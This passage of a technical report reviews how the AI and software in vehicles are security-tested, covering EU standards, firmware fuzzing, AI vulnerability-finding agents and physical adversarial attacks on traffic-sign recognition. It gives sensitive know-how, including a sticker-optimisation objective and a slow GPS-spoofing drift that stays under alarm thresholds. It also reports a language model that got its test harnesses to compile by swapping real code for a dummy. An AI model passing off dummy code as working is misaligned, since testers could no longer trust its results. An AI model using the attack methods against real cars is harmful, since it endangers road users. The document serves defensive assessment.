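| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for high-risk AI in Section A products; AI requirements for machinery |

Article 15 was originally due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. The legislators postponed it largely because the standards were late. The Commission had proposed starting the obligations only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates instead. The obligations could therefore start before the standards are ready.

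A grace period also lets a maker keep selling a model without meeting the high-risk requirements if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date and the design does not change significantly. The recital that explains this rule does not mention retraining. If retraining counts as a significant change, a maker that retrains its detector to resist a new attack will have to meet all the requirements, while a competitor that leaves its detector vulnerable will not.

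### ISO/PAS 8800 and its limits

Carmakers already have a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), but it concerns safety. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with weak performance. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI model and the AI system around it, and ISO 26262 for the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts, such as code that prepares sensor signals for the model. Engineers add ISO 21448 if the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras or radar.

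The lifecycle begins with a safety argument and a set of AI safety requirements. Engineers then specify and collect data, develop the model, and test it first alone and then inside the larger system. If it misses a requirement, they may change the data or the model, or restrict the conditions in which the car uses it. After release, they monitor the system. Abbaspour and colleagues report that any modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation. This requirement is clearer than Regulation No. 155, under which a maker may regard retraining as routine.

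Each AI safety requirement must also be traceable to requirements on the dataset, and vice versa. If a model has to recognise lane markings in rain, engineers should be able to point to the rainy images that support this and explain why the dataset includes each group of images. Such records would help an investigator trace a poisoned batch, but they would not reveal the poisoning by themselves, since an image with a hidden trigger can meet every requirement on weather and variety.

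Abbaspour and colleagues show how precise the resulting requirements can be, using the example of the hands-off driving feature that may engage only on suitable highways. The model that recognises these highways must classify at least 99% of cases correctly and lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is wrong by up to five metres. The car must also alert the driver and slow down if its position drifts by more than three metres within 30 seconds. Although the figures are only illustrative, they set specific pass marks, and Article 15 contains nothing comparable.

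But an attacker who forges satellite signals need not stay within the limits. They could shift the position by two metres every 30 seconds, which is below the drift threshold but adds up to 20 metres after five minutes. The camera and radar might expose the forgery, but the example doesn't include a test of this.

Safety calculations can also rest on assumptions that an attacker is able to break. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. One of their examples has three sensors, and the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. After an allowance for the limited data, their estimated failure probabilities are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail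 independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. Testing the complete system without this assumption would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. The saving is legitimate for accidental failures of unrelated sensors. An attacker who hides a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar together makes them fail at the same time, and the estimate then no longer applies.

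Werling and colleagues also criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already divided the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its AI components. They say existing standards do not achieve this for this level of automation. Risk from attacks is even harder to divide because attacks have no stable natural frequency. ISO/PAS 8800's scope does not mention attacks, so a carmaker needs ISO/SAE 21434 to include them in the analysis.

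### A battery model as a test case

Skoglund and colleagues applied this division of work to a model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in the worst case can release gas into the passenger compartment.

The design uses a "safety cage", a simple conventional monitor that blocks the model's output when voltage and temperature indicate danger. Engineers can assess the monitor under ISO 26262 with familiar methods. They assess the model under ISO/PAS 8800, along with the quality of its training data and whether that data still matches the battery as it is used. If the monitor does not catch every dangerous failure of the model, safety still depends partly on the model.

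The researchers tested a publicly available neural network by corrupting its inputs. The network estimates charge from the previous 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature, each scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64 bits. The researchers held one bit at a time at 0 or 1 for a complete discharge, and compared the resulting estimates with those from correct data.

Errors in voltage affected the charge estimates most, followed by errors in current and then temperature. The bits that set a number's order of magnitude mattered far more than those that set its fine detail. For instance, forcing the eleventh bit to 1 turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6. For voltage, this fault had a significant effect only when the battery was below about 44% charge, because at higher voltages the bit was already 1. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these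 temperature faults changed the charge estimates least. Testers therefore cannot judge the danger of a corrupted input from the size of the corruption.

This is useful evidence about accidental faults but weak evidence about attacks. A check that rejects readings above 1 would catch the change from 0.4 to 1.6, but an attacker would choose false readings that look normal. The slowly growing position error in Mairaj ud din and Ahmed's lane-keeping simulation shows how effective such readings can be. The safety cage might not help either if it takes voltage and temperature from the same sensors as the model, because one forged signal then corrupts the input to both.

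Skoglund and colleagues list a test method that would come closer to an attack. Testers use the model's own gradients to search for the inputs it handles worst, much as an attacker with the model's parameters would. The researchers did not run this search in their experiments, and they left the monitor's effectiveness for later work. The model's training data covered only six mixed discharge cycles and no charging, although overcharging is the main hazard.

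### Standards for AI security

Three documents deal with attackers more directly. ETSI EN 304 223, completed around the turn of 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, grouped under 13 principles that range from secure design to the disposal of data and models. Developers have to consider AI-specific threats, protect their supply chain, document their data and models, and test for security before release. The standard does not set a common series of attacks or a maximum attack success rate, so two developers could both comply after running very different tests.

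ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a Draft International Standard in May 2026, when the European draft on AI cybersecurity cited it. It can help a team decide what to test, but because it is guidance, a product cannot pass or fail it.

That European draft, prEN 18282, is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. In the text sent out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the maker first identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks based on the system's circumstances, then chooses measures against each attack listed in Article 15. The draft has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs, loss of confidential information and exploitation of the model, and on red-team testing, in which specialists play the attacker.

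The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its structure suggests that these will not be numerical pass marks. The maker identifies the relevant attacks and what the attacker is assumed to know. The whole testing clause is about four pages long and the acceptance criteria take up less than one, which leaves little room for thresholds that would suit both a lift and a medical scanner. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the maker may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation.

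This flexibility is reasonable because the draft has to cover every kind of high-risk AI, and a success rate that is tolerable for one product could be disastrous for another. But a maker that chooses the attacks, how much the attacker knows and what result is acceptable has great influence over whether its product passes.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits a few altered pixels better than a physical attack such as a large sticker on a road sign. Its broader definition of model evasion covers any attack that changes the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Makers should test against the broader definition. The draft also defines prompt injection, both direct and hidden in documents, and has a short clause on threats to generative models, but no test clause specifically for them.

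The standard's planned publication date is 12 January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Public comment in Germany closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that receives a positive response can skip the formal vote, with comments held for the next version. Criticism of the acceptance criteria may therefore not change the first edition. The Official Journal must still cite the standard.

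A carmaker can use prEN 18282 voluntarily, because the draft allows its use for AI outside the high-risk category. It does not cover conventional cybersecurity, so the car's gateway and update system would still need ISO/SAE 21434. In the table, "method open" means the document calls for tests but appears to let the maker choose the attacks and the pass mark. None of the five documents prescribes a fixed test with a common pass mark for any of these attacks.

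| Attack | AI Act, Article 15 | ISO/PAS 8800 | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (draft) | ISO/IEC 27090 (draft in May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Named, no test | Not in scope statement | General testing, method open | Specific testing, method open | Guidance |
| Poisoned data or model | Named, no test | Not in scope statement | General testing, method open | Specific testing, method open | Guidance |
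| Model theft | Confidentiality attacks named, no test | Not in scope statement | General testing, method open | Confidentiality testing, method open | Guidance |
| Prompt injection | Not named, no test | Not in scope statement | General testing, method open | Defined, no test clause of its own | Guidance |

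## How are software, firmware and interfaces tested?

Most of the software in a car or a camera is conventional, and engineers test it much the same way whether or not the product contains AI. They begin with cheap methods that cover a lot of code, such as scanning a list of components, and finish with a few expensive attacks on a complete vehicle. AI agents now do much of this work. They find flaws that older tools miss, but someone still has to check their reports, which for embedded devices often requires the hardware.

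ISO/SAE 21434 gives testers little guidance, and Wooderson describes its requirements on verification and validation as "very high-level". A companion document, ISO/SAE TR 8477, should add detail, but as a technical report it will not impose requirements. It will be organised around test objectives and leave the choice of technique open. For testing methods it will refer to SAE J3322, a recent guide from the engineering society SAE. In December 2025 Wooderson expected TR 8477 to be published in the first quarter of 2026. PAS 8475, the companion document on assurance levels, was due in the same quarter and missed that date. An assessor could use TR 8477 to ask what a test was meant to establish, but not to fail a carmaker for omitting a particular method.

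### Planning the campaign

A typical test campaign for a car starts from the threat analysis, which might include a path from the infotainment unit through the gateway to the brakes. The testers would then try to disprove the claim that no message from the infotainment unit can reach the brake ECU. Their plan records the exact hardware and software versions, the interfaces they may attack, the time available and how much they know about the design. Testers usually find more flaws per day when they have the source code, but testing without it gives a better idea of what an outsider could do.

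The feasibility ratings help set priorities, but they can be wrong, so it makes sense to keep some days free for the testers' own ideas.

| Stage | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM check | Published flaws in reused components | New flaws, and whether an attacker can reach the old ones |
| Static analysis | Suspicious code anywhere in a program | Flaws that depend on settings, timing or other devices |
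| Firmware extraction and emulation | Stored passwords, open services, flaws in the software as shipped | Behaviour that depends on real chips and sensors |
| Fuzzing | Crashes caused by malformed input | Flaws behind strict input checks, and errors that cause no crash |
| Bench test with real ECUs | Weak gateway filters, open debugging ports | Effects that need a moving car or the maker's live servers |
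| Whole-vehicle penetration test | Chains of small flaws across several units | Whatever the testers have no time to try |
| Retest | Incomplete repairs | Flaws elsewhere in the product |

### Component lists and source code

Software can quickly check an SBOM by comparing every component and version on the list with databases of published vulnerabilities. The same component may be in many products. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BlueSDK, a Bluetooth package in about 350 million cars and more than a billion other devices. It had flaws that let an attacker run code after a single action by the user. A carmaker with accurate SBOMs could look up which of its models contained the package.

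The SBOM check is only as accurate as the version numbers and databases it uses. Some developers of network software fix flaws without disclosing them, which SecurityWeek calls "silent patching". Device makers then see no reason to install the new version, and their SBOM check does not report the flaw. Binarly (2026), a firmware-security company, points out that a scanner can also report a flaw that is no longer there, because maintainers sometimes repair an old version without changing its number. A version number also does not show whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code.

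Static analysis examines code without running it. A common form traces data from a source, where outside input enters the program, to a sink, where the program does something potentially damaging, such as copying data into memory or running a system command. If nothing checks the data along the way, the tool reports a possible flaw. Many of these reports are wrong. In *FirmAgent*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a leading static tool on six firmware images. On average, only 21.6% of the functions the tool treated as sources accepted outside input, and only about 31% of the suspicious paths were real.

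Language models can find some flaws that fixed rules miss. For *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) wrote nine ECU modules, including a gateway, a boot loader and an update agent, and planted 47 flaws in them. Their system scans the code with fixed rules, uses GPT-4o to refine and extend the results, and then prompts the model again for flaws it missed. The rules alone found 16 flaws (34%), while the full system found 33 (about 70%). Much of the gain came from subtle errors of medium severity, such as two processes using the same data at the wrong moment.

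Petrovic and colleagues report 100% precision, meaning no false alarms, but they counted false alarms only in two clean files. In flawed modules, they did not penalize findings that matched none of the planted flaws. They also credited any finding within three lines of a planted flaw, even if it named a different weakness. The 70% is therefore more informative than the 100%, and it would probably be higher with a model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

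### Firmware without the device

Carmakers often lack the source code of components they buy, and outside testers rarely have any source code. Both work instead from the firmware, which they take from an update file or read out of a chip. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) lists what firmware can expose: libraries with published flaws, passwords and keys in the files, careless configuration, and open services such as a web server. A decompiler can also turn the machine code into something close to readable source code.

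Testers can then try to run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor on an ordinary computer. This lets them run many copies at once without damaging expensive hardware. But if a sensor, a radio chip or a stored setting is missing, the firmware may stop or behave in a way it never would in the car. Testers seldom reproduce the whole device. Cisco Talos' *Good enough emulation*, an account of work on an industrial energy gateway, describes how a partial imitation can be enough to find vulnerabilities.

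FirmAgent combines emulation, fuzzing and language models. Ji and colleagues found that fuzzing an emulated device reached about 90% of the places where outside data enters but only about 25% of the risky operations, because strict checks on inputs and settings blocked the rest. FirmAgent therefore uses fuzzing only to locate the entry points. A language-model agent then traces the data from those points through the decompiled code to a risky operation, and another agent writes a test input to prove that the flaw is real.

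On 14 firmware images from real devices, the tools compared as follows:

| Tool | Method | Flaws found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirmAgent | Fuzzing and language models | 182 | 91% |
| HermeScan | Static analysis | 71 | 33% |
| Hy-FirmFuzz | Fuzzing combined with program analysis | 13 | 100% |
| EmTaint | Static analysis | 10 | 37% |
| Greenhouse | Fuzzing | 8 | 40% |

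Of the 182 flaws, 140 were new. Someone checking FirmAgent's output would have to discard about 18 false reports, compared with more than 140 from HermeScan.

These numbers come from Linux-based devices whose web services Ji and colleagues could run in an emulator, and they may not hold for firmware that resists emulation. A car's infotainment unit often runs Linux too, so it could plausibly be tested this way. A brake ECU usually does not run Linux, and it needs signals from wheel sensors before it performs the functions a tester would want to examine.

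### Fuzzing networks and radios

Testers can fuzz a car through the CAN bus, the diagnostic port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, the mobile connection and other interfaces. The receiver immediately rejects most purely random messages, so fuzzers usually take a valid message and corrupt one part of it. Successful tests can be hard to spot because an ECU may crash and restart within a fraction of a second, without leaving an error report as a laptop program would. Testers therefore watch for gaps in the ECU's regular messages or changes in its power use.

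*5UGUE* (Hua, Udeshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model agent to control a test base station that exchanges 5G signals with a real device in the laboratory. The agent chooses a message, alters it, sends it, reads the device's logs and decides what to try next. To stop it from repeating itself, the researchers defined eight categories of alteration and allowed at most three tests in a row from the same category. After five tests in a row with no crash and no new behaviour, the agent has to review its strategy.

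The team tested five commercial devices with modems from two chip makers. The agent caused 167 crashes in its best runs, which took between 49 and 133 minutes. An earlier fuzzer's best runs caused 13 in 150 minutes. Because one flaw can cause many crashes, the number of distinct crashes is a better measure. The agent caused 31 distinct crashes and the earlier fuzzer six.

Across all experiments, Hua and colleagues found 46 distinct crashes. The chip makers confirmed them but already knew about 44 from other researchers. The other two came from serious new flaws in MediaTek modems, which an attacker could use to disrupt the device's connection. Finding known flaws still helps makers, because the Cyber Resilience Act forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. But the result is better evidence that agents test real hardware efficiently than that they find many flaws human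 researchers had missed.

Fuzzing also misses some flaws. Bajaj and colleagues describe a flaw in the Linux kernel that survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing because it appeared only when two operations overlapped within a very short time. An AI agent identified related functions and directed the fuzzer to them. Fuzzers also tend to miss errors that cause no crash, such as an update routine accepting a file with the wrong signature.

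This last limit matters most for learned components. A fuzzer can show that a malformed image crashes the camera software, but it can't detect that the perception model has missed a pedestrian in a well-formed image, because the software still runs normally.

### On the bench and in the car

For a bench test, engineers connect real ECUs on a table using the same type of wiring as the car, while a computer simulates the missing parts, such as the engine and the wheel sensors. They can then test the plan's claim directly by sending a brake command from the infotainment side and checking whether the gateway forwards it. They can also open the housings and look for active debugging ports. Breier and Hou's review of published attacks suggests that this is worth doing.

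A whole-vehicle penetration test includes the maker's cloud service, the phone app, the key and the driver, which bench tests leave out. Testers try to combine weaknesses that look minor on their own, for instance a careless password reset in the app, a service left open in the infotainment unit and a slightly too permissive gateway rule. They can also observe how the car behaves during an attack and whether the driver can still steer. These tests are slow and need a nearly finished car, so they come late, when changing the design costs most.

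A failed attack proves little by itself, so a useful test report includes how long the testers worked, what they knew, what they tried and what they left untested.

After developers repair a flaw, testers repeat the attack on the new version. They should also try variations, since a hurried repair may block only the exact input in the bug report. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw.

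### Pwn2Own Automotive

The best-known public tests of automotive products take place at Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest in Tokyo. Its organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, buys information about software flaws and passes it to the makers. Teams prepare their attacks in advance and demonstrate them on stage. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Childs, 2025) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) give the totals for the two latest contests.

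| Year | New flaws | Prize money | Average per flaw | Targets included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | about $27,000 | Tesla modem and infotainment, other infotainment units, chargers |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | about $18,000 | Chargers, including Tesla's, and infotainment units |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | about $14,000 | Chargers, infotainment units including Tesla's, Automotive Grade Linux |

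The largest single prize at the Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 hacking contest was $60,000, for an attack on an Alpitronic fast charger through its charging connector (Kovacs, 2026, *Infotainment, EV Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $1M at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). Another team received $35,000 for taking over Tesla's infotainment system with a USB stick.

The average payout depends partly on the organisers, who set the prices and pay less for a flaw that another team has already used. A new flaw in a Kenwood or Alpine unit earned $10,000 on the last day in 2025 but $5,000 on the last day in 2026. The falling average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that cars are getting easier to hack.

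The contest shows that skilled people can break into products on sale, including those from well-known brands, and it gives makers details they can act on. It cannot show what share of products is vulnerable, because the targets are not a random sample and teams enter when they already have a working attack. A product that no one attacked may be secure, or its prize may have been too small. Most of the targets are chargers and infotainment units that owners buy separately, which vehicle type approval does not cover. Breaking into one of these infotainment units also does not show that an attacker could control a vehicle's brakes, because the contest units are not connected to a gateway or brake ECU.

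Collisions, in which several teams bring the same flaw, are perhaps the most interesting result. Childs lists 13 successful attempts on the last day in 2026, and seven of them relied at least partly on a flaw that was already known. In principle, overlap of this kind can indicate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams independently find ten and eight flaws in a charger, and four are the same. If all flaws were equally easy to find, the total would be about

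10 × 8 / 4 = 20.

The two teams have found 14 flaws between them, so about six would be left. Real flaws differ in difficulty and teams find the easy ones first, so this estimate is too low. Contest entries suit this method even less, because a team needs only enough flaws to win and may keep the rest to itself. A carmaker could get a better estimate by hiring two testing teams that do not talk to each other and asking each to report every flaw it finds.

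### Does AI work on unfamiliar code?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, Anthropic reported thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The model built 181 working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two by Anthropic's previous flagship.

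Schneier and Lie doubted that this would carry over to products like the ones in this report. They argued that language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They thought Mythos was probably weakest on industrial controllers, medical devices and older embedded systems, but added that an attacker who knew such a field well might still use the model very effectively.

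Newer results have largely resolved the doubt about embedded code. In November 2026 the security firm Forescout tested ten TCP/IP stacks common in industrial, medical and other connected equipment. These stacks are the software that lets devices communicate over a network. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers used generally available Claude models and that some of the software came only in compiled form. They confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, of which 66 were new. About half of the new ones were of high or critical severity. The automated analysis took about ten hours, checking the results took about 80 hours, and the model fees were $1,200 to $2,300.

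Forescout compares these 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because it leaves out the time spent building the system and the earlier project covered more stacks. The researchers also wrote the system's 32 scanning rules from flaws they had found in the past, and they had already studied seven of the ten stacks. The result therefore also supports the other half of Schneier and Lie's argument, that a model is most effective when used by someone who knows the field.

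Another November result concerns EDK II, an open-source project on which most server firmware is based. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a critical flaw that an internal model discovered, and Google's AI found it independently. Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times and that both auditors and fuzzing projects had missed the flaw. This is strong evidence that AI can outperform earlier checks on firmware, but weaker evidence about obscure code, since EDK II is public and widely used.

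*LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) examines Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The researchers first used static analysis to look for places where an attacker's input might influence a safety decision. Across 185 packages, they found 482 possible paths from an outside input to an output that matters for safety. The code had 1,789 checks on whether a value was within a range or threshold, but only 22 on whether data was missing or out of date. The second kind of check matters if an attacker can delay or replay messages.

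They then selected 740 places and asked two language models to write a test harness for each, a small program that sets up the code and feeds it hostile data. They confirmed no weaknesses. The better model's harnesses compiled on the first attempt 64% of the time, and the other model's 6%. Most failures occurred because the models could not connect the harness to the many other packages that the code depends on. When the researchers let the better model repair its errors, all its harnesses eventually compiled, but largely because the model had replaced the real code with a dummy. All 37 crashes in the fuzzing stage came from a dummy.

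Haque and colleagues conclude that the barrier is building the software, and they warn that their result is not evidence that Autoware is secure. They used two freely downloadable models on local computers, without the tools that stronger agents have. Forescout's system and FirmAgent both succeeded where people had prepared a way to run the code. A carmaker has a working build of its software, so it can remove much of this barrier for its testers, while an outsider has to start without one.

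On this evidence, it is no longer reasonable to rely on unusual embedded code as protection against AI. It is still unclear how much worse the models do on such code, because none of these studies tested the same system on familiar and unfamiliar code under equal conditions. None of them tested a production brake or steering ECU.

### False alarms and real hardware

Schneier and Lie also complained that Anthropic had not said how often Mythos raised false alarms. Security contractors had agreed with Mythos's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but that figure does not measure how many reports were wrong altogether. In results since then, the share of reports that were false alarms has ranged from almost none to almost all.

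The rate of false positives varied widely. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), the pseudonymous maintainer of radare2, an open-source program for analysing software, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service and spotted no false positives. In the Windows drivers that Bajaj and colleagues studied, most of the agents' suspicions were wrong. Forescout's system was in between, with 99 of 312 candidates (32%) confirmed as flaws.

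These figures measure different things, because Anthropic's service had already discarded any findings it could not reproduce, whereas Forescout's 312 were candidates awaiting that check. The difference also reflects how easily each system could run the code. Radare2 runs on an ordinary computer, so the service could trigger each flaw and attach the crash log. Bajaj and colleagues had no easy way to run the drivers and relied on a mathematical simulation of short stretches of code.

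Companies have begun to build their methods around this problem. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* describes a process where some agents report every suspicion and are not allowed to filter their own findings. Each finding must then pass three more stages, called refute, prove and judge, before an engineer sees it. This uses more computing but less of the engineers' time. Forescout's 80 hours of checking came to about 15 minutes per candidate, which is manageable for ten pieces of software but would add up quickly across the 100 or so ECUs in some cars.

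Confirming a flaw in an embedded device may require testing the device itself. In one of Bajaj and colleagues' firmware tests, an agent found blank encryption keys in the code and reported a serious Bluetooth flaw. To confirm it, the agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, suggested models, and had them connect and operate the equipment. The recorded traffic showed that the device never used that part of the code, and the agent withdrew its finding. A tester who had read only the code might well have reported the flaw to the maker.

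Hardware also limits how fast an agent can work. Forescout used AI to adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another model. *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* (ITPro) reports that this took eight and a half hours and cost about $536 in fees, and that experts had to steer the AI away from dead ends. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the experiment left the controller permanently disabled. A laboratory with only a few prototype ECUs therefore has to test more carefully than one using emulated devices, which can be copied and crashed freely.

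AI has therefore changed the cost of the early stages much more than that of the late ones. Scanning all of a product's code now costs so little that an assessor could reasonably expect any carmaker, and most camera makers, to do it before each major release. The assessor should ask how many findings the maker confirmed by running the code and how many it dismissed after only reading them. Makers will probably need more test benches, because their agents will report suspected flaws faster than a few engineers with a few ECUs can check them.

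## Do attacks on a vehicle's perception work on real cars?

Some attacks work on real cars, but far less often than the original research papers suggest. When researchers tried to hide road signs from four production cars, 2 of 30 attacks worked. Attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there seem to work much better. Most published attacks on vehicle sensors have never been tested in the real world.

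Testers have to put deceptive patterns, objects or signals in front of the sensors to find out when a model misreads a scene, because fuzzing does not reveal this. They can measure an attack's success at the model level, by the model's output alone, or at the system level, by what the whole car does or shows the driver. The two results can differ widely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks with a misdetection rate above 70% had no effect on the vehicle once the researchers included tracking, planning and control.

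### From a substitute model to an unknown one

Carmakers keep their perception models secret, so an outside attacker usually designs a pattern on a substitute, such as a freely available object detector, and hopes that it also fools the model in the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

Suppose the attacker wants a sticker, or patch, that makes a stop sign undetectable. The attacker collects many photos of stop signs, adds the sticker to them by computer, and looks for the sticker design δ that will

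minimise the average over x and c of L(f(x ⊕ c(δ)), y) + λN(δ).

Here x is a photo and c is a random set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. The term x ⊕ c(δ) is the photo with the sticker pasted in as it would look under those conditions. The substitute model f processes this picture, and the loss L measures how far its output is from y, the answer the attacker wants, which here is "no sign". N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce and very fine detail that a camera would blur, and the weight λ sets how much this penalty counts.

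The computer starts with arbitrary colours, calculates how a small change to each would affect the total, adjusts them all slightly and repeats. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 such steps to design a pattern for the body of a car. Averaging over viewing conditions is essential, since a sticker designed for a single photo would probably stop working as soon as the car moved. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which a program repeatedly searches for the change in background that weakens the patch most and then improves the patch against that background.

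The finished sticker transfers if the car's model relies on visual features similar to those the substitute model uses, which is often not the case. Ju and colleagues' pattern shifted the apparent position of a vehicle by up to 0.68 metres on the detector they designed it for. On other detectors, no transferred pattern shifted it by more than 0.13 metres. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) transferred attacks between two driving models. The attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in one direction and 12.8% in the other.

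A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a model is robust, because it partly reflects the attacker's lack of knowledge about the model. An attacker who has extracted the model from a used ECU can optimise the sticker directly against it. Carmakers already have their models, so they should test them this way instead of relying on transfer attacks.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test of transfer attacks on production cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the makers, they do not reveal which four they tested, and call them C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises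 both.

The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide signs: RP2, SIB and FTE. They designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested each version on five pairings of car and sign. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

The researchers put the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Without an attack, the cars displayed every sign correctly.

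| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful attacks were against C2's stop sign recognition, and the same car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. Success also depended on the substitute model used to design the attack. RP2 worked only when designed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when designed on YOLOv5.

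Laboratory results poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE had by far the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed every time in these tests. RP2 had the worst record but hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. A carmaker that tested only the attack with the highest published success rate would have missed both weaknesses.

Every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination, but the lack of mixed results suggests that the outcome depended more on the match between pattern and car than on chance. The failures are unlikely to come from poor reproductions of the attacks, because the reproductions did about as well as the originals or better on the substitute models used in the original papers.

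Wang and colleagues tested the cars only in bright daylight and at very low speed, and they recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous, because the figure counts all sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four.

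### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. C2 displayed the stop sign until it had passed the spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit as they passed it. C1 did not retain the sign. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds.

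This kind of memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. As the car approaches a real stop sign, its model has many chances to detect it, and the car stores the sign after a single detection. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to prevent every detection, while an attacker who wants to fake one needs to cause only one false detection.

The researchers turned this into two system-level metrics. They divide the approach into n distance ranges and measure the attack's success rate at the model level in each, f₁ to fₙ. For hiding attacks, the estimated success against the whole system is

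SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/nvt),

and for appearing attacks, which fake a sign, it is

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(d/nvt).

The model can detect the sign from distance d, the car drives at speed v, and the system needs time t to store a detection. The car therefore has d/(vt) chances to store the sign as it approaches. The exponent corrects for any difference between this number and the number of ranges the testers measured.

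Suppose there are ten such moments, and testers find that the attack works 90% of the time at each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of faking a sign at least once is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is almost exactly 100%. At the model level, both attacks would have the same 90% success rate.

In real driving, the moments are not independent, because the car sees the same pattern in much the same light throughout. If each attack either succeeded at every moment or failed at every moment, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. The true figure for hiding probably lies between 35% and 90%, so testers should treat SysHA as a low estimate.

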